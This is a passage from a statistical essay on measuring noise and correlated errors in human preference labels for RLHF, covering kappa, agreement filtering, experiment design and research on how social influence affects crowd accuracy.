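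The shortcut gives estimates of 13.1% label noise for the unscreened, held-out raters and 16.4% for the screened training raters. It would be strange if screening had made labels worse. The two groups could have been equally noisy if ρ was zero among the training raters and 0.17 among the held-out raters, or the held-out raters may have had easier comparisons.

More recent agreement rates vary widely, depending largely on the task. For *GDPval (2025)*, a test of AI models on professional work, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time, so haste alone doesn't explain low agreement. For *STATe-of-Thoughts (2026)*, people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

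| Raters | Agreement | Noise if ρ = 0 | Noise if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, held-out | 77.3% | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| InstructGPT, training | 72.6% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| *GDPval* experts | 71% | 17.6% | 20.2% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56% | 32.7% | 42.5% |

A small correlation changes the noise estimate more when agreement is lower. At 56% agreement, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 adds almost 10 percentage points to the estimated noise, and ρ cannot exceed 0.12. Much of that noise may also be honest differences in what people find persuasive.

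### Why kappa doesn't solve the problem

Many papers give Cohen's kappa (κ) instead of the agreement rate. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected from two raters who choose at random but keep their usual proportions of each answer. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and can handle more than two raters.

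If the two responses appear in random order, raters should choose each position about half the time, so E is about 50% and κ is simply 2A − 1. An agreement rate of 73% becomes a kappa of 0.46. Substituting the formula for A gives

κ = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)ρ

Kappa therefore also depends on both the raters' accuracy and the correlation between their errors. A kappa of 0.46 is consistent with 16.1% label noise if the errors are independent, or 26.1% if ρ is 0.3. Two raters who copied their answers from the same series of coin flips would have a kappa of 1 and label noise of 50%. Kappa corrects only for the agreement expected if each rater chose at random separately, so it doesn't remove agreement that comes from copying, a shared rule of thumb or a shared mistake.

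Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same. In one check for *PairPref (2026)*, a test of how AI models use remembered preferences, one annotator approved all 200 items and another approved 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was zero. With only one rejection between them, there was no evidence of whether they would recognise the same bad items, so the low kappa doesn't show that the labels were bad. This is more of a concern for questions such as "Is this response harmful?", where most answers may be no, than for comparisons in random order.

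Some preference datasets use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, for instance, raters record how strongly they prefer a response, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The weighted kappa treats −1 against +1 as a small disagreement, but those raters chose different responses, so a reward model trained only on which response was chosen would receive opposite labels. A high weighted kappa therefore doesn't guarantee a high agreement rate in the sense used here.

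### Agreement after outlying labels are gone

Developers often discard labels that disagree with the others and then measure agreement on what remains, which can inflate the result. As an extreme case, suppose five raters choose between two responses by flipping coins, and the developer keeps the three labels that agree best. At least three of the five labels must match, so the published agreement would be 100% on every comparison, even though the labels would contain no information about which response was better.

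Real preference scales are finer and real raters do better than coins, but the effect is still large. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published weighted kappa at each step:

1. For all the labels that three to five raters per comparison had given, it was 0.489.
2. They kept the three closest labels on each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons on which even those three were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843.
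3. They dropped comparisons whose average preference rounded to zero, and it rose to 0.878.

No rater changed a label between the first figure and the last, so the whole rise comes from selecting for agreement.

The newer HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues filtered by the same rule, has a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attribute the high kappa to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to filtering. Filtering alone raised kappa by almost 0.4 in the 2024 dataset, so it probably accounts for much of the high kappa here too, and the 0.890 isn't comparable with the 72.6% for InstructGPT.

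For the original *HelpSteer2 (2024)*, the vendor not only kept the three most similar ratings but also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. After this filtering, kappa for helpfulness was 0.706. *Diverging Preferences (2024)* converted individual annotators' scores for HelpSteer2 into preferences and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. On another dataset, with four labels per comparison, the weighted kappa was 0.268. Filtering explains only part of the gap between 0.706 and 0.389, because the first figure measures agreement on ratings of single responses and the second measures agreement on preferences between two.

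Some recent work still leaves out raters who agree less with the others. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges (2026)*, six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one person whose agreement with the others was lower (0.49, against 0.56 among the other five) and reported an alpha of 0.47 for the remaining five. They disclosed this and checked one of their rankings with the sixth person included. In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one called the pair a tie and the other chose an answer. An agreement rate that leaves out ties, as Stiennon and colleagues' did, will therefore be higher than one that counts them as disagreements.

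Filtering by agreement is riskiest when raters talk. Suppose four of five raters choose the longer response because of a rule they picked up in a chat room, and the fifth rejects it because it contains a false claim. The filter discards the fifth rater's label, which raises agreement but makes the labels worse. Anyone judging a dataset should ask for the agreement rate among all the private labels before any filtering.

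### Asking the same rater twice

Two kinds of error affect how often raters agree. A rater may make a slip, which they might not repeat on another day, or may hold a settled view that differs from the target answer. Giving the rater the same comparison again after a delay helps to separate the two.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* tested how consistently people chose between answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

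If a rater has a settled preference on each comparison and slips independently each time, the shortcut formula converts the 68% consistency rate into a slip rate of 20%. The true rate of reversals may be somewhat lower, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. The estimate is also rough, because there were only ten participants. Differences in taste between raters can't explain the inconsistency, because the participants were judging what they themselves wanted.

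Other ratings can be just as unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale.

Comparing the two kinds of agreement is more informative than either alone. Call the same-rater consistency C. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone, the rate B at which two raters' settled views agree follows from

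2B − 1 = (2A − 1) / (2C − 1)

Suppose the 40-rater project has an agreement rate of 73% and a consistency, C, of 85%. B is then 83%, so the raters hold different settled views on about one comparison in six. More careful work would reduce slips but not those differences. If C were also 73%, B would be 100%, and every disagreement would come from slips.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens (2026)*, stable differences between annotators clearly caused more disagreement than careless mistakes did. Annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original, even with the order of the responses reversed. But annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with alphas from 0.33 for similarity of meaning to 0.61 for similarity of form. Each annotator seems to have had a consistent standard that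 the others only partly shared.

However, repetition can't show whether a settled view is right. B can be 100% whether raters all hold the correct view or all hold the same mistaken one. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator will look reliable in every consistency check while measuring something the developer didn't ask for. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria and using statistical tests to find groups that read them differently.

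A rule that raters learn from each other is just as hard to detect by asking the same question twice. A rater who has read a chat message saying to choose the longer response will choose it both times, and so will everyone else who read the message. To measure how much such messages correlate labels, a developer needs answers from outside the group or an experiment that controls which raters can talk to each other.

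## Measuring how much communication correlates labels

Raters who can talk may make the same mistakes for reasons other than talking, so their error correlation, ρ, doesn't by itself show how much communication matters. A developer also needs ρ for similar raters who label the same comparisons but cannot talk. The difference between the two values is the effect of communication. The best way to measure it is to choose at random which raters may talk and to include enough gold items to distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers.

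### Estimating ρ from gold items

When two raters label a gold item, both are right, one is right or both are wrong. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, and w the share of items on which both raters are wrong. If the raters are equally accurate,

ρ = (w − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If the raters erred independently, both would be wrong on a share e² of the items, so the numerator is the share of double errors above e². Dividing by e(1 − e) makes ρ equal 1 when the raters always err together. If the raters have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, then e₁e₂ replaces e², and √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)) replaces e(1 − e).

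Suppose a developer sends 400 gold items to two groups of raters, one silent and one free to talk, and collects two labels per item from each:

| | Silent raters | Talking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 298 | 310 |
| One right | 84 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 30 |
| Agreement rate | 79% | 85% |
| Label noise | 15% | 15% |
| ρ | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Talking raised agreement by 6 points without making the labels more accurate. It raised ρ by a little over 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the items are independent. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.41. Even 400 gold items give only a rough estimate, because ρ depends heavily on the small number of items that both raters got wrong.

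Copying is harder to detect in preference labels than in answers to questions with many options. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) looks for copying by sorting the tasks two workers share into those where they gave the same true answer, the same false answer or different answers. If a question has 20 wrong answers, two people who give the same one probably didn't work separately. A comparison has only one wrong answer, so two raters who both get it wrong always give the same answer, and only the number of comparisons they both get wrong is informative.

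Mistakes in the gold answers inflate ρ. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the gold answers are wrong. On those items, both raters will usually be correct, and the developer will count them as making the same error. The formula will then give a ρ of 0.15 instead of zero. Using the same gold items for silent and talking raters removes much of this inflation from the difference between their ρ values. The gold items should also be as hard as ordinary comparisons and look like them, since raters who recognise a gold item can warn each other about it.

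### Why silent raters also make the same mistakes

The silent raters' ρ of 0.18 could come entirely from differences in difficulty. It matches the earlier example, in which everyone gets the easy half of the comparisons right and raters working alone get the hard half right 70% of the time. More generally, if raters working alone get comparison i right with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p, then

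ρ = variance of pᵢ / (p(1 − p))

The variance of pᵢ is zero only if all comparisons are equally hard. In the example, pᵢ is always 0.15 above or below its average of 0.85, so ρ is 0.0225 / 0.1275, or about 0.18.

Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether the dog in a photo was a Siberian Husky or a Malamute. Among workers who labelled alone, the majority chose the wrong breed for about 20% of the photos. If all the photos had been equally hard and workers had usually been right, a large majority vote would almost never have been wrong. Some photos evidently misled most people. Shared habits of judgment can have the same effect, and Eickhoff, in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, treats them as a source of bad labels separate from cheating.

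If both groups label the same comparisons, subtracting the silent raters' ρ from the talking raters' ρ removes the part due to difficulty, unless talking changes which comparisons are hard. Suppose that, in the same example, discussion makes half of the hard comparisons easy for everyone and changes nothing else. The share of double errors falls from 4.5% to 2.25%, but ρ rises from 0.18 to 0.24 because the remaining errors are concentrated on fewer comparisons. Developers should therefore report label noise and the share of double errors alongside ρ.

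### Assigning groups at random to talk or stay silent

In the strongest design, the developer divides raters into groups and randomly chooses which groups get a chat room. The other groups have the same guidelines, hours and pay, but no channel for talking about the work. The developer sends each test comparison to two members of a group with a chat room and two members of a group without one. Because the assignment is random, the two sets of groups differ in background and skill only by chance, so the difference in ρ estimates the effect of having the chat room.

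Raters in the silent groups may still talk on an outside forum, as many workers did in the study by Yin and colleagues. If they do, the experiment will underestimate the effect of talking. The developer can ask raters afterwards, anonymously, whether they discussed the work. Dropping those who admit it would undo the randomisation, so the main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group.

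If researchers answer questions in the chat room, the experiment also can't separate their influence from that of other raters. One solution is to add a third set of groups that receive every message from the researchers but can't send any. The difference between these groups and the talking groups then comes from the raters' own messages.

Raters may also quit more often under one arrangement than the other. To guard against this, Ho and Yin gave every worker four solo tasks and two discussion tasks, so that neither version of the job looked longer or duller. A random half of the pairs had the discussions first and the other half had them last, and nobody knew the order in advance. Ho and Yin could then compare the opening tasks, when only some workers had a partner to talk to.

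Random groups can also reveal a rule of thumb that affects comparisons labeled by only one rater. Suppose the rate at which raters choose the longer response has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If raters work silently in groups of five, the group averages should have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points (5/√5), because individual habits partly cancel out. If the raters in each group talk and settle on a common habit, the standard deviation of the group averages could be the full 5 points, while raters within a group would choose the longer response at nearly the same rate. Developers can look for this pattern without shared comparisons or gold items, but they need many groups to measure it well.

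### How many comparisons, and how many groups

An experiment needs enough comparisons to distinguish a real effect from chance. Call the agreement rates of silent and talking raters A₁ and A₂. The usual formula for the number of doubly labelled comparisons in each arm (the silent groups together, or the talking groups together) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₂ − A₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise in agreement from 73% to 78%, the term in square brackets is 0.3687 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,160 comparisons per arm. With two labels per comparison, the two arms need about 4,640 labels in total, or 116 for each rater in the 40-rater project.

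If silent raters err independently and talking leaves accuracy unchanged, that 5-point rise means ρ went from zero to 0.19. Smaller correlations also matter, but detecting them takes many more comparisons. A ρ of 0.1 would raise agreement by only 2.7 points, and detecting that takes about 4,100 per arm.

More accurate labels could produce the same rise, so some of the comparisons have to be gold items.

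The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is wrong when the developer randomises groups. Suppose the 40 raters form eight groups of five, four talking and four silent, and each group labels 290 comparisons twice, for 1,160 comparisons per arm. Groups differ for reasons unrelated to the chat room, such as a careless member or a patient supervisor. If the groups' true agreement rates vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between the arms rises from 1.8 points to 2.8. Power falls from 80% to about a third, partly because four groups per arm are too few to estimate well how much groups vary. Even with unlimited comparisons, power would be only about 50%. Reaching 80% would take about 11 groups per arm, or 110 raters in total.

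Counting the possible random assignments shows the same problem without assuming how much groups differ. Six groups can be split into three talking and three silent in 20 ways. Even if every talking group agreed more than every silent one, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 assignments, or 10% of the time. With eight groups there are 70 ways and the chance falls to 2.9%, so an equal split needs at least eight groups to meet the 5% standard.

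A developer with few raters can measure each group's agreement before anyone talks, randomly choose which groups may talk, and then compare how much agreement changes in each group, which removes the effect of lasting differences between groups. Randomising pairs instead of larger groups gives many more units from the same number of raters. Ho and Yin had 388 workers in their dog experiment alone, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) randomised 2,784 people in an experiment on how humans judge AI-generated suggestions, so studies with hundreds of units are feasible. But two people who talk for two minutes may influence each other quite differently from 20 people who share a chat room for months.

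### A private label, a discussion and a second label

Developers who can't keep raters apart can still record each rater's label before they talk. In Ho and Yin's discussion tasks, both workers first answered alone. They then entered a chat room, saw each other's answers, had two minutes to talk, and each submitted a final answer. They earned a ten-cent bonus for a correct final answer and nothing for agreeing. Comparing the first and final labels shows who changed their answer, in which direction, and whether the change was towards the right answer.

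Raters might change their labels on a second look even if nobody spoke to them, so comparing labels before and after a discussion can't isolate its effect. In an earlier example, raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and repeated their own choices 85% of the time. If a second look halved their careless slips, agreement would rise to nearly 78% without any communication. Some pairs should therefore label again after a silent pause of the same length, and the developer should subtract the change in their agreement rate from the change among pairs who talked.

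The first label may also differ from the one a rater would have given without expecting a discussion. Ho and Yin's workers spent 21 seconds on their private answer to each dog photo when they knew they would discuss it, against 16 seconds when they expected to work alone. Knowing about the partner made private answers significantly more accurate only in an audio transcription task, so this problem seems modest. It would be more serious if raters feared an argument with a forceful colleague and chose the answer that seemed easiest to defend.

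This design mainly measures how discussion affects labels on the comparison being discussed. To detect a rule of thumb that raters pick up and reuse, the developer also needs private labels on later comparisons. Two experiments included later solo tasks. Ho and Yin found no significant difference in accuracy on solo tasks after discussions, unless an expert had given feedback and the tasks involved the same concept. In *Cicero* (2018), a study of structured arguments between crowdworkers, later solo accuracy on one task was 73.9% after discussion and 66.7% without it, also not a significant difference. These results don't rule out a lasting correlation, because two people can pick up the same habit and still be right as often as before.

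### Pairs inside and across groups

Some projects already have groups, such as teams at different contractors, and the developer can't reassign anyone. The developer can still compare the agreement rate between raters in the same group with the rate between raters in different groups on the same comparisons. If the 40 raters worked in eight teams of five, only 80 of the 780 possible pairs would be inside a team, and random assignment would send those pairs only about 310 of the 3,000 shared comparisons. A better plan is to collect three labels per comparison, two from one team and one from another. Each comparison then yields one pair inside a team and two across teams, and its difficulty affects all three.

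The extra agreement inside teams reflects everything that teammates share, including a supervisor, a shift, a local reading of the guidelines and perhaps a similar background, so it estimates the effect of belonging to a team. Communication may account for only part of that effect. The comparison can also miss communication altogether. If a rule of thumb reaches all eight teams through a public forum, agreement rises both inside and across teams, and the difference stays close to zero.

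*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) describes a way to find people who copy from each other by comparing the ratings of each pair. It was tested on a company's survey in which 123 people rated 20 products from 1 to 10. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted to sharing answers, in about six groups of two to eleven people. The method subtracts each product's average rating and flags any two people whose remaining ratings have a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. It caught about 95% of the colluders, and about one in seven of its flags was wrong or involved someone who hadn't confessed. Copying had shifted the average rating by at least 5.33% for half of the products, and by almost 18% for one.

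This is direct evidence of strong correlation among human raters, but these raters copied to avoid work, and the dataset had more collusion than usual. The method also needs many shared items. In simulations it became highly reliable with about 25 tasks per worker, whereas an average pair in the 40-rater project shares fewer than four. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that it may work less well on tasks with correct answers, where two accurate people will look like colluders.

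Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, tried to solve that problem by modelling how people label when they work alone. They then estimated how often each pair must have colluded to explain any extra agreement. One of their public datasets has labels from 39 people who identified which of two similar blue birds appeared in each of 108 photos. The number of suspicious pairs, out of 741, depended entirely on the model of solo work:

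- If everyone is equally accurate, 446 pairs appear to collude.
- If each person has their own accuracy, 305 do.
- If each person can also be better at recognising one bird than the other, none do.

The last model also identified the correct bird in 88% of the photos, against 76% for a majority vote, so the apparent collusion was probably just people making the same kind of mistake. But a more flexible model doesn't always reduce the number of flagged pairs. In a dataset of duck photos, the same model flagged 301 of 1,310 pairs at first, then 878 after Song and colleagues gave it the true proportion of photos with ducks.

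KhudaBukhsh and colleagues showed that outright copying of ratings can be detected without true labels, so *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) goes too far in stating that collusion is impossible to detect without them. For labels with two options, though, Song and colleagues' results suggest that the statement is close to the truth. They expect gold items to improve their method.

### Before and after a chat channel opens

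The weakest of these designs compares labels from before and after raters gain a way to talk to each other. It is also the cheapest, because a developer may already have the data. Coyne notes that Bai and colleagues kept a Slack channel for hard cases in their 2022 RLHF project. If a project opened such a channel partway through and kept dated labels, an analyst could check whether agreement or ρ jumped when the channel opened.

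Anything else that changed around the same time could explain a jump in agreement. Raters gain experience, weak performers leave, and researchers may rewrite the guidelines for the same reason they open the channel. The comparisons can change too. Suppose raters agree on 65% of hard comparisons and 85% of easy ones. If the share of easy comparisons rises from 40% to 65%, overall agreement goes from 73% to 78%, even if nobody uses the channel. Better AI models could lower agreement by producing responses that are harder to tell apart, which would hide a real effect of talking.

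A developer can reduce these problems by setting aside a pool of comparisons at the start and drawing a fresh random sample from it each week, so that difficulty stays about the same. Opening the channel to different groups in different weeks also helps, because the groups still waiting show what would have happened without it. If the developer chooses the order at random, this becomes a randomised experiment.

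### What researchers have measured so far

Experiments with AI suggestions give some idea of what happens when annotators see the same outside opinion. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators labeled passages by the kind of reasoning they contained. Those who saw a model's suggestions agreed with the model slightly more than those who didn't, by about 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha. But an annotator with suggestions and one without agreed as much as two annotators without them, so the shared influence was weak. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of the suggestions they saw.

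Explanations may be more persuasive. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for sponsored posts on social media, with and without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations raised agreement overall, and by 10.6% for the pair who had agreed least, but they did not necessarily raise accuracy.

Several public datasets give each rater an ID, but an ID doesn't show whom the rater talked to. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, found that, of the methods they tested on 17 real datasets, one that allows for correlation between workers had the highest average accuracy. This suggests that correlation is common in ordinary crowdsourced labels. It is weak evidence that workers talked to each other, since workers who made similar mistakes on similar items without talking would produce the same result.

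RLHF data are often harder to analyse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that rater identities are not reliably available in RLHF datasets and that detailed records of who received which task are often missing. Ghafouri and colleagues could, however, follow individual annotators in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

No published study appears to have measured how much communication correlates RLHF preference labels. Ho and Yin could have estimated ρ before and after discussion in their crowdwork experiment, because they knew each dog's true breed and had both partners' answers at each stage, but they reported error rates instead. In *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) later treated higher correlation as one of the drawbacks of letting workers talk, and accounted for it in a method for deciding when discussion is worthwhile.

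The closest published figures for preference labels come from OpenAI, whose researchers agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed and 73% of the others. These figures don't measure ρ, but they help with planning a study. If talking raises agreement by 22 points on the comparisons that raters discuss, and they discuss one in ten, overall agreement rises by 2.2 points. An experiment would need about 6,200 doubly labelled comparisons per arm to detect that, before allowing for differences between groups.

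## When discussion makes labels more accurate and when it does not

OpenAI's researchers agreed on far more of the comparisons they had discussed, but we can't tell from their agreement rates whether discussion made them right more often, because it can spread mistakes as well as correct answers. Experiments on this have mainly used factual questions, whose answers can be checked. Some found that influence makes a crowd's judgment worse, and others found that it helps. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if we separate estimating a number from choosing between two options, and the accuracy of individual answers from the accuracy of the crowd's verdict.

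### Estimating a number

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the harm that influence can do, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers, depending on the question, students saw nothing, the group's average or every member's estimate. They earned money for getting close to the truth, but not for matching one another.

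Lorenz and colleagues named three harmful effects:

- **The social influence effect.** Estimates became less diverse, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. They measured diversity as the variance of the estimates, and the group's error as the squared distance between its average and the truth, both on a logarithmic scale.
- **The range reduction effect.** The truth moved towards the edge of the group's estimates. They sorted the 12 estimates and gave the group a score of 6 if the truth lay between the two middle ones, falling to 0 if it lay outside them all. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one.
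- **The confidence effect.** Students rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates. It rose among those who saw other people's answers, compared with those who didn't.

Someone who relied on such a group would see close agreement and growing confidence, and could easily trust it too much.

The same results imply a benefit, however, because of a simple identity for squared errors:

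average individual error = group error + diversity

Suppose the truth is 16 and two people estimate 10 and 30. Their average is 20, so the group error is 4 squared, or 16. The diversity is 100 and the average individual error is 116. If they talk and both settle on 20, the group error is still 16, but the average individual error falls to 16. When diversity falls and the group error stays the same, individual estimates must have improved on average. Farrell argued in a 2011 letter that influence had benefited the individuals in the Lorenz experiment. Lorenz's team replied that such improvement can go together with "collective tunnel vision".

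The accuracy of individual labels matters more when a developer collects one label per comparison, because the reward model learns directly from those labels, while the accuracy of the vote matters more when the developer collects several labels per comparison and trains the model on the result of the vote.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron reanalysed the Lorenz data with a different measure of error and more powerful statistical tests, and concluded that influence had helped (*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, 2014). Group error also fell slightly under influence in the original analysis, but for a reason specific to these questions. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high (838 murders, when the true number was 198), while the geometric mean, which Lorenz and colleagues used to judge the groups, was slightly too low, at 174. Students who saw the inflated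 average raised their estimates, which brought the geometric mean closer to the true number.

Gürçay and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students could give reasons as well as numbers. Students answered 16 factual questions alone, discussed each one for 90 seconds in online chat groups of 8 to 10, and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Other students answered twice without a chat and did not improve significantly on any. Unlike Lorenz and colleagues, Gürçay and colleagues found no consistent rise in confidence.

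The chat may have helped because people with less accurate first answers changed them more. On 12 of the 16 questions, the group members with the best first answers moved less than the others, and on all 16 the members with the worst first answers moved more. When well-informed people keep their answers and others move towards them, the group's average also improves.

This can fail if a few people have most of the influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested estimates in 34 groups of 40 people. In decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, the average estimate became more accurate after people communicated. In centralised networks, the group's accuracy depended entirely on how accurate a few influential members were. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) describes this experiment but credits it to a different author.

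In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the outcome depends on both the shape of the network and the estimates people start from. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model, in which the crowd's initial accuracy and diversity determine how much influence helps.

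Another way to limit the power of a few people is to hold many small discussions and average the results, as Navajas and colleagues did in 2018. Researchers now cite their experiment, among others, as evidence that influence improves estimates. Keeping the groups separate helps statistically because a persuasive mistake in one can't spread to the others.

### Why choosing between two options is different

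People who estimate a number can compromise on a value in between, which is often more accurate than most of their initial estimates. Raters who choose between A and B cannot compromise this way. If 60% of a group favours A, no member can answer "60% A", so a group that converges must converge on A or B. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that the initial majority therefore usually grows, whether or not it is right. People in the majority have little reason to switch, so most who switch come from the minority.

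Whether accuracy rises depends on how many raters switch in each direction. Let p be the share of raters who are right before they talk. Let a be the chance that a right rater switches to the wrong answer, and b the chance that a wrong rater switches to the right one. Accuracy rises if

(1 − p) × b > p × a

If 80% of raters are right before discussion, wrong raters must be more than four times as likely to switch as right raters for discussion to make labels more accurate. That will often be true, because wrong raters will find that most people disagree with them. If 40% are right, wrong raters need only be more than two-thirds as likely to switch as right raters. But the right raters are then outnumbered, and if people follow the majority, wrong raters may not be even that likely to switch.

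For a worked example, suppose each rater asks three others, chosen at random, and adopts the view of at least two of them. If a share p of raters were right before, the share right afterwards is 3p² − 2p³. Now suppose that raters working alone are right 80% of the time on the easier 70% of comparisons, and 40% of the time on the harder 30%:

| | Easier comparisons | Harder comparisons | All comparisons |
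|---|---|---|---|
| Labels right before copying | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| Labels right after copying | 89.6% | 35.2% | 73.3% |
| Verdicts right in a very large vote, before or after | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Average label accuracy rises by more than 5 points, but labels on the harder comparisons become less accurate. A very large vote would still pick the same response on every comparison. On the harder ones, however, 64.8% of raters now choose the wrong response instead of 60%, which makes the crowd's mistakes look more certain.

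A developer who had only the agreement rate would overestimate the benefit. If two raters label each comparison and consult different people, copying raises their agreement rate from 63.2% to 73.3%. The usual shortcut, which assumes independent errors, would suggest that label noise fell from 24.3% to 15.9%, when it actually fell from 32% to 26.7%. The error correlation ρ rises from 0.15 to 0.32 because copying widens the gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons.

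In a very large pool of raters, repeated copying would raise average accuracy to 76.4% after the second round, but further rounds would lower it until it settled at 70%. By then nearly all raters would hold the view that most of them started with. A majority vote on their private labels would have given the same verdicts without any discussion.

This example is artificial, but a model designed to fit real experiments gives similar numbers. In Yang and Grenier's *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, the chance that someone gives the right answer is

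(1 − w) × I + w × x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Here I is the chance of being right alone, x is the share of other people who are right, and w is the weight given to them. The fraction exaggerates any majority. Yang and Grenier set w to 0.75 to reproduce an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which people saw one another's votes and revised their own. With that weight, one round of revision raises the share of people who are right from 80% to 90.6%, but lowers it from 40% to 33.1%.

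*The Crowd Classification Problem* tested the prediction with a new dataset and three older ones. When people exchanged only votes, the initial majority nearly always grew, so groups tended to improve if most members started out right and to get worse if most started out wrong.

Exchanging numbers before voting doesn't reliably solve this. Becker and colleagues imagine a committee that can buy software for $100,000 or build it for an unknown cost that is actually below $100,000. Before discussion, the average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% of members wrongly vote to buy. After discussion, the average is $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% vote to buy. Two members whose estimates were below $100,000 move towards the average, end up above $100,000 and switch their votes. Very high estimates come down, which improves the average without changing any votes.

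Preference datasets that record how strongly a rater prefers a response have the same weakness if the developer later reduces the scores to a winner and a loser. Discussion could make the average score more accurate while moving more raters' scores to the wrong side of zero.

### Votes cast one after another

Influence can also change a group's majority answer, especially if people vote in turn and see earlier votes. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt tested this with two-choice questions, such as which of two shapes is larger or when the French Revolution began. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions in the laboratory. Some could see how many earlier members had chosen each answer, and others could not.

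Each of eight sessions included 25 easier questions, which most people could answer correctly alone. Majorities of people who answered independently were right 179 out of 200 times (89.5%), while majorities of people who saw earlier votes were right 160 times (80%). The independent majorities did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. Individual votes, however, were more accurate when people could see earlier ones.

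When raters influence each other, individual votes can become more accurate while majority votes become less accurate. Suppose each of 13 raters would be right 70% of the time alone, on comparisons of equal difficulty. If they all vote independently, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. Now suppose three raters vote privately and the other ten copy whichever answer is ahead. The majority of the first three is right 78.4% of the time, so the copiers are too, and the average accuracy of all 13 rises to 76.5%. But the majority of all 13 always matches the majority of the first three, so its accuracy falls to 78.4%. Copying concentrates the correct votes in groups that would usually have reached the right answer anyway.

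A shared chat room can produce much the same situation. The first one or two raters to post their views on a difficult comparison may influence everyone who reads them before labelling. The later labels then look like independent support for the early ones.

Frey and van de Rijt repeated the experiment online with groups of up to 100 people. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong early majority remained after 100 votes.

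On questions that most people got wrong alone, seeing earlier votes sometimes helped. In the laboratory, individual accuracy on five such questions was 56.8% with influence and 40.7% without it. In the online groups of 100, individual accuracy was similar with influence (37.1%) and without it (38.3%), but majorities were right 30% of the time with influence and 9% without it. When people vote independently and are each right 38% of the time, the majority of a large group will rarely be right. If people follow early votes, some groups will start with the right answer by chance and stay with it. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that early correct votes may also have made later voters see the question differently. The evidence is limited because they designed the experiments around easier questions, and smaller online groups showed no such benefit.

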